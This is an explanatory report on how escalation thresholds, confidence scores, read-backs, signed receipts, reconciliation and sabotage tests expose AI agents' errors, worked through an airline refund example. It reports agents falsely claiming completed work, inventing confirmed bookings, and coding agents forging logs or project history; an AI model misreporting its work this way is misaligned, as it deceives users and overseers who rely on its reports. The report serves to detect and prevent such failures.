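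Human performance also depends on why a case reaches a person. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When an algorithm called in staff because a customer seemed frustrated or skeptical, customers came back with the same problem 6 percentage points more often than when people handled the whole chat, and ratings were 0.928 points lower. Ratings fell less, by 0.524 points, when staff stepped in on their own before the algorithm alerted them. Frustrated customers may have harder problems, so the delay in bringing in staff may not explain the whole difference. But a company that measures its clerks' error rate on ordinary requests could badly underestimate their error rate on escalated ones.

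### Same accuracy, different amounts of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI and two universities, used 750 clinical audits to measure how much human review 16 agent systems would need to meet a given standard. In one audit, the agent searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. Cases below a confidence threshold go to a human reviewer.

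The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On one half, they chose the threshold that required the least review while keeping the estimated combined accuracy of agent and reviewer at least five percentage points above the target. They then tested that threshold on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy reached the target. Adding the five-point margin raised the share of system and target combinations that qualified from 46% to 95%, because a threshold that just meets a target on the cases used to choose it often misses that target on new cases.

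For a target of 76%, two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on cases not sent to review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated accuracy of agent and reviewer together | 82.8% | 85.6% |

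GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5 because its confidence was a poorer guide to its errors. If the researchers had chosen cases for review at random, either system would have needed to send about 48% of them to clear the target and the margin. Using stated confidence instead reduced that share by roughly 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 19 for Sonnet 5.

The comparison at 76% probably understates the difference, since Sonnet 5 also ended up more accurate. To reach an estimated 85% accuracy on the second half of the cases, Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% of them reviewed and GPT-5.4 needed 59.2%, although these thresholds were chosen with the results already known. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (−0.12).

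Some systems' stated confidence is too coarse to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and it met the 76% target with the margin only when every case was sent to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC (0.71) but needed review on 61.9% of cases, because the nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. A developer could fix this by finding a finer-grained signal, even if the model got no better at the task.

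Sending every "indeterminate" verdict to review and applying the confidence threshold only to the rest did about as well as using confidence alone. The average share reviewed across all targets was 48.9%, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. The systems were right in 49% of their indeterminate verdicts and 76% of the others. An airline could test whether escalating every request of a certain type, such as group bookings, works as well as asking the agent how sure it is.

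The researchers assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time on any case, however difficult, and did not test this with actual reviewers. The assumption ignores that reviewers may do worse on cases an agent finds hard, may go along with its wrong verdicts, and may cause delays. When the researchers lowered the assumed accuracy to 80%, nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to review to meet the 76% target.

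Sonnet 5 depends less on this assumption than GPT-5.4 does. At the chosen thresholds, Sonnet 5 qualifies if reviewers are right at least 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 needs them to be right 81% of the time. The published results imply that each agent was right in about 55% of the cases it sent to review. Reviewers who caught half of the errors and left every correct verdict alone would therefore be right about 78% of the time, which is enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

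### Comparing agents at equal coverage

An agent can achieve a very low error rate by attempting almost nothing. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at knowing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates at the same coverage (the share of questions answered).

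The paper applied this to two ways of getting a model to abstain, testing three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. One way trains the model to say when it doesn't know. The other lets it answer everything and uses a separate confidence score to withhold the doubtful answers. When both answered the same share of questions, a leading training method called TruthRL had a lower error rate than the original model with a separate score, because it answered more questions correctly. It was no better at choosing which questions to skip. About 84% of the questions it skipped were ones the original model got wrong, compared with 85% for the best score that needed no extra training.

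When the researchers trained the models only for accuracy and then added a separate score, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The separate score lets a company change the coverage at any time by moving the threshold. TruthRL's coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings, even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. The models were small and answered trivia questions, so the result may not carry over to agents that take actions. But an airline choosing between two agents can make the same comparison by setting both to escalate 20% of the same requests and counting the errors in the rest.

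### Unnecessary referrals

Most of the cases an agent escalates are ones it would have got right. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, measured this for a method in which a model lists the facts it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if the average is at least 90%. The method was tested with eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%.

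Each model referred about 100 questions on average. It had answered 31.3% of these incorrectly when it had to answer every question. It had answered the rest correctly, so there were about two unnecessary referrals for every useful one. This is still much better than chance, since only 13.1% of random referrals would have been useful. Declining 12.4% of the questions at random would have cut wrong answers only to about 11.5%. Some of the correct answers behind the "unnecessary" referrals may also have been lucky guesses, which are common when there are only a few options.

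A threshold can be right even when a high share of escalations are unnecessary. In the airline example, the agent would have handled 230 of the 300 escalated requests, or 77%, correctly. As a group, the 300 are still worth escalating, because 23% of them would have been errors, far above the airline's limit of about 5%.

A company should also track the escalations an agent fails to make. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports tests of a bank's agent that sorts customers' problems and escalates some to staff. More than 90% of its escalations were appropriate (precision), and it made more than 90% of the escalations it should have made (recall). If only the airline agent's errors count as necessary escalations, its 300 escalations have a precision of 23% and a recall of 70%.

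### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that worked on an airline's requests last month may have worked only by luck. Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that will probably keep the selective risk below a target on new cases. The airline first runs the agent on a sample of requests whose right answers it knows. Starting with the strictest threshold, it calculates the error rate among the requests the agent would complete and adds a margin for chance. It then relaxes the threshold step by step and keeps the last one for which the total stays within the target.

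In the simplest version, the condition is:

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)) ≤ target

Here *n* is the number of sampled requests above the threshold, and δ is the airline's accepted risk that the guarantee will fail. With δ at 10% and 700 completed requests, the margin is 4.6 percentage points. An observed error rate of 4.3% therefore supports a guaranteed rate of 8.9%, so the airline can promise an error rate below 10% but not below 5%. A tighter formula that accounts for how little the outcomes vary lowers the guaranteed rate to 7.2%. To guarantee 5% with the simple formula, the airline would need about 29,000 completed requests with known answers.

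Kotte tested six open-weight models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Even the best of three formulas could guarantee the target error rate in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, mainly because the models made too many errors to begin with. Over five repetitions, the guarantees it did give held on new cases from the same dataset all but once in 409 times.

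The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the sample. Suppose the airline introduces a type of fare that the agent misunderstands, and the agent confidently gets 30% of those refunds wrong. If those refunds make up a tenth of the requests it completes, its selective risk rises from 4.3% to 6.9% at the same threshold. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. These changes were severe, because the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data and the target was 10%.

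Milder changes can break the guarantee too. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) kept the same questions but changed the order in which easy and hard ones arrived. With a target error rate of 5% on school mathematics problems, conformal risk control failed in all ten runs under two of these orderings, and the error rate reached 14.6% in one of them. A method that updates its estimate as results come in stayed within the target in every run.

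Updating works only if the company learns how its cases turned out. Kotte tried a common method that adjusts the threshold after each answer, and it also missed the target in 14 of the 16 tests. Kotte proves that a sufficiently unfavorable change can always break the guarantee of a method that receives outcomes only for the cases it completes, unless the method stops completing cases. A method that also received information about what would have happened in the cases it declined met the target in all 16 tests. The airline could get that information by comparing each refund the agent proposed with the one the clerk made. But it would also need to know which completed refunds were wrong, including the silent errors.

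### Queues and tired reviewers

The calculations so far assume that a clerk is free whenever the agent escalates a case. If the clerks can take only 200 of the 1,000 requests, the airline gets a selective risk of 5.0%. To reach a lower target, it has to hire more clerks, find a better ranking or stop offering the service for some kinds of request.

Waiting times rise sharply before the clerks reach full capacity, so a slightly stricter threshold can turn a tolerable delay into an unacceptable one. Suppose one clerk averages ten minutes per case. Under standard assumptions about random arrivals and handling times, the average wait is the handling time multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the clerk is busy. At 4.8 cases an hour, the clerk is busy 80% of the time and customers wait an average of 40 minutes. At 5.7 cases an hour, the average wait is more than three hours.

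*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for comparing whole deployments instead of models, warns that a human checker can reduce severe failures but make a system unusably slow. It also points out that a system short of computing capacity may turn off an automatic check under heavy load. The airline's managers could do much the same by loosening the threshold on a busy day, which would raise the error rate when the clerks had the least time to notice errors.

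More escalations can also make each review less careful, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In the airline example, the agent gets 40% of the riskiest 100 requests wrong, but only 23% of the riskiest 300. Changing the model can cause the same problem. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that escalation behavior varies substantially between models, so an airline that upgrades its agent and keeps the old instructions could send its clerks twice as many cases, or hardly any.

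### What containment rates hide

Customer-service companies often report a containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person. A failure that nobody escalates therefore counts as a success. With 300 escalations, the airline's containment rate is 70%, and the agent gets 30 of the contained requests wrong. If the agent stops escalating and confirms every refund, containment rises to 100% and wrong refunds rise to 100.

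Counting only the requests completed correctly still makes never escalating look better, because the agent completes 900 correctly when it escalates none and 670 when it escalates 300. The airline needs to look at the escalation rate and the error rate together. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes monitoring both rates, along with measures of customer satisfaction, while a new version of an agent handles 1% to 5% of the traffic.

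*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of both kinds from a live deployment at T-Tech, but not an absolute error rate. The agent operates the software that support staff use. A second model, trained on staff decisions to accept or reject the agent's suggestions, scores each important action. The agent carries out the action if the score is high enough and otherwise hands over to a person.

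In a seven-day trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions without staff. The time staff spent per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds. Other staff, who didn't know which group a case came from, scored whether the problem had been resolved correctly, and the groups' scores showed no statistically significant difference. That is encouraging, but a small increase in errors could have gone undetected.

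The 45% automation rate also shares a weakness with containment rates, because it can include customers who give up or who return the next day with the same problem. If the agent is waiting for a customer's reply and none arrives in time, the session counts as automated, and a later message starts a new session.

T-Tech sets its threshold so that staff would accept a required share, such as 90%, of the actions the agent takes. Staff approval is an imperfect measure of correctness, since 37% of the rejections in one sample reflected personal preferences or optional steps. If quality measures worsen for one type of request, the company returns only that type to human approval and retrains the models on new examples. This limits the damage when requests change, but only if the errors affect those measures.

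The error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) evaluated another deployed customer-support agent. Experts found at least one error, such as an irrelevant question or an unneeded action, in 9.3% of its interactions, compared with 25.9% in the control group. In a separate assessment of 722 conversation segments, only 0.7% contained a critical error. An airline that set its threshold by the broader definition would escalate many requests to prevent mistakes that do it almost no harm.

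## How can false claims and swallowed errors be made visible?

An agent that falsely confirms a refund has no reason to escalate the case, so a clerk may never see the error, even with a stricter escalation threshold. The airline has to find it by checking something other than the agent's own report. Wu's record of 22 silent failures shows how such errors stay hidden, and several 2026 experiments have measured what exposes them.

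### Five kinds of silent failure in one system

The system Wu studied runs on a single Mac. It gathers notes and news, has language models summarize them, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 further checks on how the system was set up. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

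| Kind of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or operating system | 1 | A safety wrapper relied on a command that macOS lacks, so it reported every tool as unavailable |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | An alert read only "502: Bad Gateway" |
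| Error turned into false text | 4 | A model wrote about a crisis that never happened |
| Skipped step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The last group includes the 60-day backup failure and the 13 hours without replies. Wu found that how long a failure went unnoticed did not depend on the code's complexity. Mistakes within a single program were usually found at the next test or run. The failures that went unnoticed longest were between components, where no test ran, such as between the list of jobs and the actual schedule.

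People discovered roughly 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would. Unit tests found almost none of the failures, partly because Wu didn't count a failure as an incident if a test caught it in time. The 70% figure may also be high because the owner was unusually attentive.

Wu classified the incidents with the help of Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the incident reports. No independent reviewer checked the classification. Because the study covers only one system on one computer, it is good evidence of how errors can hide, but not of how often each kind occurs elsewhere.

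### From a malformed character to an invented crisis

The four incidents in which an error turned into false text are the ones Wu calls "fail-plausible". The clearest began with one malformed character in text collected from the web:

1. A nightly job sent about 290 notes to a language model to look for notable developments. One note contained the malformed character.
2. The character stopped the program while it was writing a request, so the request was cut short.
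3. The next program in the chain rejected the incomplete request with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job printed this error to the same output channel as its findings, so the system stored the error text as a finding.
5. A second request asked a model to find patterns in the findings. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a company that hosts AI models.
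6. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

Wu separates three layers of cause in nearly every incident: a trigger, an amplifier, and a concealer, which keeps people from noticing the failure. Here the trigger was the character and the amplifier was the shared output channel. A status file that contains "ok" regardless of the outcome is an example of a concealer. Deleting the character would have fixed that night's digest, but another malformed note could have started the same chain. The most important repair was a single redirection of error messages to a separate channel.

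A fail-plausible output can also arise without an error message. In another case, a model received a list of research papers relevant to the owner's project and announced a public release of the project that never happened. Wu added shared instructions against unsupported claims to all nine jobs that use a language model. In one job, this made the targeted kinds of claim, such as long chains of cause and effect, 53% to 92% less common. These figures measure the output's wording, not its accuracy. Wu treats such instructions as the last line of defense.

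A false claim can also create records that seem to support it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation page it had not captured. It then added two events to a real calendar, with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. A traveler who doubted the agent and checked the calendar would have found the booking listed there.

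### Reading the record back

The most direct check on a refund is to look it up in the payment system before telling the customer that it has gone through. This catches a missing refund whether the agent never called the payment tool, the tool failed, or the tool returned a success message without issuing the refund.

Tools sometimes report success without acting. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, tested commands that prompt the user before acting, for example to confirm that a file should be deleted. When the commands had no way to receive an answer, 18 of 156 returned the success code without doing their task. Seven of eight widely used programs for running agents launch commands without a way to answer prompts when no terminal is attached. The share among all commands is probably much lower, because the test included only commands that prompt the user.

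The best test of a read-back rule comes from mechanical design. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), four models wrote code for parts such as brackets and flanges, and a program measured each finished part. Each model attempted 13 tasks three times under each condition, for 156 attempts per condition. A silent failure was a valid part that the agent declared finished although it did not meet the specification.

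| Condition | Silent failures | Correct parts | Completion claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without measurements | 22 | 64% | 64% |
| Measurements available, but the agent could finish without seeing them for its final version | 14 | 64% | 68% |
| The agent had to see measurements of its final version before finishing | 5 | 78% | 96% |
| A separate checker, using the same model, decided whether the part was finished | 4 | 62% | 96% |

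Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the rule, because the agent could get the same measurements in both. The measurements did not include the target dimensions or a verdict, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification. The drop from 14 silent failures to 5 could be due to chance, but the rise in correct claims is far too large for that. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the second condition three months after the third for two of the models.

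With the rule, the models read and wrote an average of 4,400 tokens (pieces of words), up from about 950 with a single attempt. The rule also did not stop every false claim. In one of the five remaining failures, the agent noted in its final reply that a hole was only half the required length, but still declared the part done.

How much a read-back helps depends on the model. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gave agents false reports of success or failure and compared their final claims with and without access to the true state. Access reduced wrong claims by 48 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already worded its reports cautiously enough to avoid these errors. False successes made up only 3% of failures in Advani's telecom tasks, perhaps partly because the customer could see the result.

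### A refund that exists but was not owed

Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 refund requests and makes 50 errors that no other check catches. In 25 cases, it confirms a refund that it never made. In 10, it pays the refund twice or pays a different amount from the one it told the customer. In the other 15, it pays what it told the customer, but the fare rules did not allow the refund.

A read-back that only checks whether the booking has a refund catches the first 25 errors, or 50%, which lowers the required accuracy from 95% to 91%. If the program also compares the amount and counts the payments, it catches 35 errors, and the required accuracy falls to 86%. That saves about $6.80 per request, far more than a database query costs. The program still misses the 15 refunds that were not owed, because the record contains exactly what the agent meant to put there.

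The check needs the fare rules to catch those. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs for agents' tasks, includes a component that supplies rules the task does not state. Removing this component lowered the system's agreement score on τ2-bench from 0.79 to 0.47 but made no difference on SWE-bench. A coding issue may contain most of what a checker needs, while a customer's message rarely includes the airline's refund policy.

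A read-back done too soon can also mislead the agent. Large systems often keep several copies of their data, and a copy that has not yet been updated will not show the refund. If the agent concludes that the refund failed, it may issue a second one. The same can happen when the refund goes through but the reply is lost and the agent sees only a timeout.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated such faults in two office workflows. In the harshest setting, an agent that retried without first checking the record repeated an action in 72% to 76% of runs. Checking first cut this to 20%. The checks had to examine every required field, because a half-written invoice record would pass a check that only confirmed the record existed.

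In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as one that checked and then retried. The first completed about 80% of tasks and duplicated actions in 20% of runs, while the second completed 72% and duplicated actions in 28%. The simulation is small and used one inexpensive model, but it suggests handing uncertain payments to a clerk instead of retrying them.

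The airline can also attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each refund request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the payment system doesn't pay again. When Wang deliberately dropped the reply to a completed action, interfaces with this kind of protection reduced duplicates by 57 percentage points. The protection fails if the agent creates a new label for the retry, so the label should come from the customer's request.

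### Who decides that the refund is done?

Giving an agent more evidence is not always enough. The agent that noticed its half-length hole already had all the evidence it needed. The airline can instead have a separate program decide whether a request is complete. The agent asks to close the request, and the program marks it complete only if the payment record matches the booking and the amount. This catches false claims that the agent makes even after seeing the record.

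A fixed program seems to be better than a language model at deciding whether a claim is supported. *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in research papers, compared the two on the same claims and evidence. The rate at which claims were wrongly marked as supported was 6.8% when fixed code assigned the final status and 12.4% when a model did.

Having a separate checker decide whether the agent can claim completion also holds up some correct work. In the design experiment, the checker allowed a claim in 57% of attempts, compared with 81% when the agent decided after seeing the measurements. Most of the attempts without a claim had produced no valid part, but the checker held back 11 correct ones. At the airline, each case like that would take up a clerk's time and keep a customer waiting.

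The program also has to judge whether the whole request was completed, in addition to checking each step. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex controlled robots, and most of their failed runs ended with a claim of completion. Telling the agent about each failed grasp or placement lowered that share only from 87.5% to 81.2%. When a fresh judge saw only the final images, which the agent had already received, it recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

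If a customer asks for refunds on two bookings and the agent refunds only one, every payment check will pass. The program that closes requests therefore needs a list of the changes the customer asked for. If the agent writes that list and leaves out the second booking, the program will close the request anyway.

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides an agent's work into phases and blocks the next phase until set conditions hold. With its ordinary software, GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts to set up a web server that publishes files from a code repository. With StateM, it had to send a file through the whole process and fetch the resulting page before finishing, and it succeeded all five times. The paper tested StateM as a whole, including new instructions and lessons from earlier failures, so it does not isolate the effect of this check.

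StateM's rules for business tasks include rereading records after a change and comparing planned changes with actual ones. On a mix of new tasks and tasks used to develop the rules, scores rose from 63% to 75% for budget approvals but fell from 93% to 89% for managing an online store's stock. On the new tasks alone, the average across six kinds of work rose only from 84.7% to 85.2%. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop in the stock tasks to a first version that did not track the right conditions, such as which emails the agent had already sent. They also warn that a receipt the agent writes itself is not proof.

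### Receipts and daily reconciliation

A useful receipt comes from the system that did the work. For a refund, it could be a transaction number that the payment system issues and a program can look up. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes coding agents that claimed to have reversed a change when they had not, and others that forged logs or a project's history. An agent could similarly invent a transaction number or quote a real one from another customer's refund, so the program should also check that the booking and amount match.

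*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) extends this to every tool call. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, recording details such as the number of results. A claim with no receipt suggests that the agent invented the call. If the agent never mentions a receipt, it may have left that call out of its report. The receipts also expose misreported results, such as when the agent reports five and the receipt lists three.

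Matching receipts to ordinary prose is harder. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) used a small language model to find claims of completed actions in an agent's replies and compare them with signed receipts. In 60 live tests, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 replies that were fine. If the airline's agent made 50 false claims in 1,000 replies, these rates would produce about 48 correct flags and 363 false ones. At $5 per false alarm, the check would still save more than it cost, but clerks would find a real problem in about one flag in nine.

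The airline can avoid much of this by having the agent enter the amount and transaction number in fixed fields. tianpan.co's *Silent Success*, a practitioner's article without measurements, recommends logging the agent's claims separately from the tool's results and raising an alert when they differ.

Receipts do not help if the tool is wrong, a case that Maxwell's design explicitly excludes. For example, a payment system might issue a receipt number for a refund that the bank later rejects. Daily reconciliation can catch this by comparing the refunds the agent claimed with the bank's statement. If a claimed refund is missing from the statement, a customer is still waiting for the money, while a refund the agent never claimed may be a duplicate.

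The comparison has to go line by line, because the daily totals still agree if the agent misses one $686 refund and pays another $686 refund twice. It should also start from the customers' requests, since a request that the agent dropped without reporting it will appear in neither list. The main burden is sorting out harmless mismatches, such as a refund that the airline records just before midnight and the bank records the next day. The comparison doesn't catch refunds that were not owed or prevent harm that occurs before it runs.

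The reconciliation program should report mismatches without correcting them. Wu built a similar program to compare the list of jobs with the actual schedule, and let it repair differences automatically. Because the two recorded a job's name differently, the program added duplicate entries on three occasions. At an airline, the equivalent would be paying refunds twice.

### Error messages that keep their cause

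Some false claims begin with an error that reached the agent without enough detail to explain the failure. Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row with only the message "502: Bad Gateway". It failed because earlier jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's reply included this information, but it passed through three programs in sequence, and each passed on less of it.

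Suppose the airline's payment company rejects a refund because the customer's card has expired. The booking system shortens this to "payment failed", and the agent receives only "error 502". The agent may then retry a refund that cannot succeed, or tell the customer that the refund is being processed. If the agent had known the card had expired, it could have asked for another one. Preserving the cause of an error requires changing every program that passes the error along, and removing card numbers and passwords from the messages. This won't help when a tool fails without producing any error.

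Yang and colleagues measured how much such information helps by testing RECEIPT, which detects when a command is waiting for an answer, stops it, and reports the program's name and question to the agent. Across 225 runs with five older open-weight models, agents made 34 false claims of success when commands could receive no answer, and 9 with RECEIPT. To isolate the effect of the report, the researchers also stopped commands in the same way without explaining why. In runs with otherwise identical connections, the explanation reduced false claims from 20 to 8.

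The models used about 80% more tokens with RECEIPT than when commands could receive no answer, partly because the commands no longer ended immediately. In a separate test, RECEIPT missed 15% of the waiting commands. Searching the transcripts afterwards was no substitute, since a text classifier that flagged 10% of the runs found only 6 of the 34 false claims.

### Diagnostics and fallbacks

An agent should receive error messages marked as errors, in a separate field from the data it reads. If a lookup of the fare rules fails and the error text appears where the rules should be, the agent may invent a policy to make sense of it. Alerts can cause the same trouble in a conversation. In one of Wu's cases, an automatic alert entered the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing a security setting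 on the Mac.

Separating the two takes little work in any one place, but developers have to do it everywhere a program passes text to a model. It exposes failed lookups, but not lookups that returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a fare of $86 instead of $686.

A fallback is a substitute that a program uses when its normal method fails. If the exchange-rate service is down, the airline's agent might convert a refund at last week's rate, and the amount would look normal. In Wu's system, the model request for a weekly review failed, and the system sent out leftover headings as if they were the review. The status file recorded that the model had worked, and nobody noticed the failure for weeks.

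Every fallback should therefore add a mark that stays with the result. The program that ran for five days without its filter logged the fallback, but nobody read the log entry. For the refund, a note such as "converted at last week's rate" should appear in both the customer's message and the ledger. The airline then has to review the marked refunds, and staff may ignore the marks if there are too many. The rule also doesn't cover substitutions that no developer planned, such as a rate the agent guessed.

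### Breaking the system on purpose

If a check never reports a problem, the system may be healthy or the check may not be working. Sabotage testing distinguishes the two. Someone introduces a fault on purpose, sees whether the check reports it, and then removes the fault.

Wu learned that checks need to be tested with planted faults after finding 67 that had been running empty code for months. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a settings file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran an empty instruction, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass each time. Wu found the problem when a new check passed despite a fault planted to test it. Other tests of this kind revealed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

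The airline could run such tests on a copy of its payment system:

- Delete a refund after the agent has made it. The closing program should refuse to mark the request complete.
- Pay a refund twice. The reconciliation should list the extra payment.
- Reject a payment because of an expired card. The agent should receive that reason.
- Turn off the exchange-rate service. The refund should carry a mark.

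Each test should continue until the alert reaches a person. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, a nighttime filter silenced one alarm, and another alarm wrote a warning to a log without alerting anyone. A restart program reported success without checking that the system was running. The tests take staff time, and the airline has to repeat them whenever it changes the software.

Sabotage testing covers only faults that somebody thought of. When Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents, the checks that existed before each one would have fully prevented none of them and given a partial warning of only two. In 12 incidents, the problem was of a kind that no check covered. In 13, the checks Wu added afterwards would stop at least half of the ways the same failure could recur. Planted faults can also help estimate how many real errors remain, but only if they resemble the real ones.

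A working check may still be too lenient. Rodrigues and colleagues found that their own grading program had passed an 8-millimeter-thick plate with holes only 5 millimeters deep, although the holes were supposed to go all the way through. The program had counted the holes without measuring their depth. After the researchers tightened it and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 passes became failures, revealing 17 of the 48 silent failures that the first version had missed. The airline should therefore plant near misses as well as obvious faults, such as a refund for the right amount that went to the wrong card.

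## How can wrong figures and faulty code be made visible?

The airline can detect a missing refund with a single lookup, but it can detect a wrong total in a report only by producing a second number that should match the total.

Suppose the airline's agent uses three tables to report revenue from April to June. The payments table has 100,000 rows, one for each booking, which total $30.0 million. The refunds table has 4,000 rows, which total $1.2 million and are entered as negative amounts. The routes table lists the route of each booking. The agent reports payments less refunds for each route, and the total across all routes should be $28.8 million.

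### Six errors in a revenue report

The airline could add five checks:

- Row counts: a program compares the number of rows before and after each join.
- Control totals: a program compares the payments and refunds that the agent used with the totals in the accounting ledger.
- Range checks: a program flags impossible values, such as a route with negative revenue.
- Source links: every figure in the report has a link to the query and table cells behind it, so a program can rerun the query and compare the results.
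- Recomputation: a program gets the total another way, here by subtracting withdrawals from deposits in the bank account that handles ticket sales.

Now suppose someone plants six errors, one at a time:

| Planted error | Effect on the report | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Return trips have two rows in the routes table, so the join repeats their payments | Revenue is too high | Row count: 100,000 before the join and 120,000 after |
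| The date filter leaves out payments from June 30 | Revenue is $330,000 too low | Control total: payments of $29.67 million instead of $30.0 million |
| An outdated code assigns another route's $400,000 of refunds to a small route with $150,000 in sales | The total is right, but two routes are wrong | Range check: the small route has revenue of −$250,000 |
| The agent miscopies one route's revenue into the summary | $4.28 million instead of $4.82 million | Source link: the query returns $4.82 million |
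| The program subtracts the negative refunds, which adds them | The total is $31.2 million | Recomputation: the bank account gives $28.8 million |
| The agent counts revenue when customers pay, but the finance director wanted it counted when they fly | $28.8 million instead of $26.8 million | None |

Some of these errors would fail more than one check. The control total would also reveal the repeated payments if the program compared it after the join, but the row count shows which join is at fault. A row count alone can miss errors, because a join that drops 500 payments and repeats 500 others still returns 100,000 rows.

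A check also must not repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent calculated the control total from its filtered data, that total would also leave out June 30, and the two totals would agree. A second program by the same model might also subtract the negative refunds, so the bank account is a better source. But card payments take days to reach the bank, so the airline has to allow for some difference. If it allows $500,000, the comparison will miss the $330,000 from June 30.

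Source links expose miscopied and invented numbers, but not faulty queries. The $31.2 million figure has a valid link because the query returns that number.

The sixth error passes every check. Of the $28.8 million, $6 million was for flights after June, and customers had paid another $4 million before April for flights during the quarter. The ledger totals and the bank account match the report because they also go by the date of payment, so only someone who knows what the director wanted can find this error.

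If the six errors were equally common, the five checks would catch 83% of them. To keep silent errors below 0.1%, the agent would then need to be 99.4% accurate, compared with 99.9% without checks.

### Assertions and property-based tests

A developer can build some of these checks into the program as assertions. An assertion that the join returns as many rows as it received would stop the program at the faulty join, exposing the error before anyone reads the report. But an agent that can edit the program can also delete the assertion or add code that ignores the exception. Someone also has to choose the right condition, and the programmers who judged AI-written assertions recognized only about half of the wrong ones.

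A property-based test checks whether code follows a stated rule on many generated inputs. Suppose the airline's refund code subtracts a $50 fee from the fare. An ordinary test checks one example, such as a $636 refund on a $686 fare. A property-based test might require that the refund is never negative or larger than the fare, then try a thousand fares. For a $30 fare, the code returns −$20, which reveals a case nobody had thought of. The rule is weak, though, because code that omits the fee and refunds the full $686 also satisfies it.

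The two kinds of test can complement each other. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds for 16 short programming problems whose official solutions contained bugs. Each kind exposed 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they exposed 13. The researchers removed defective tests first, so a team that used the model's tests unfiltered would also get false alarms. An agent's bugs may also differ from those in the benchmark's solutions.

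Property-based tests can also find bugs in large, mature programs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used two AI systems to write such tests for ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated existing reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23. This is good evidence that the tests expose real bugs, but we can't calculate what share of bugs they catch because nobody knows how many the programs contain.

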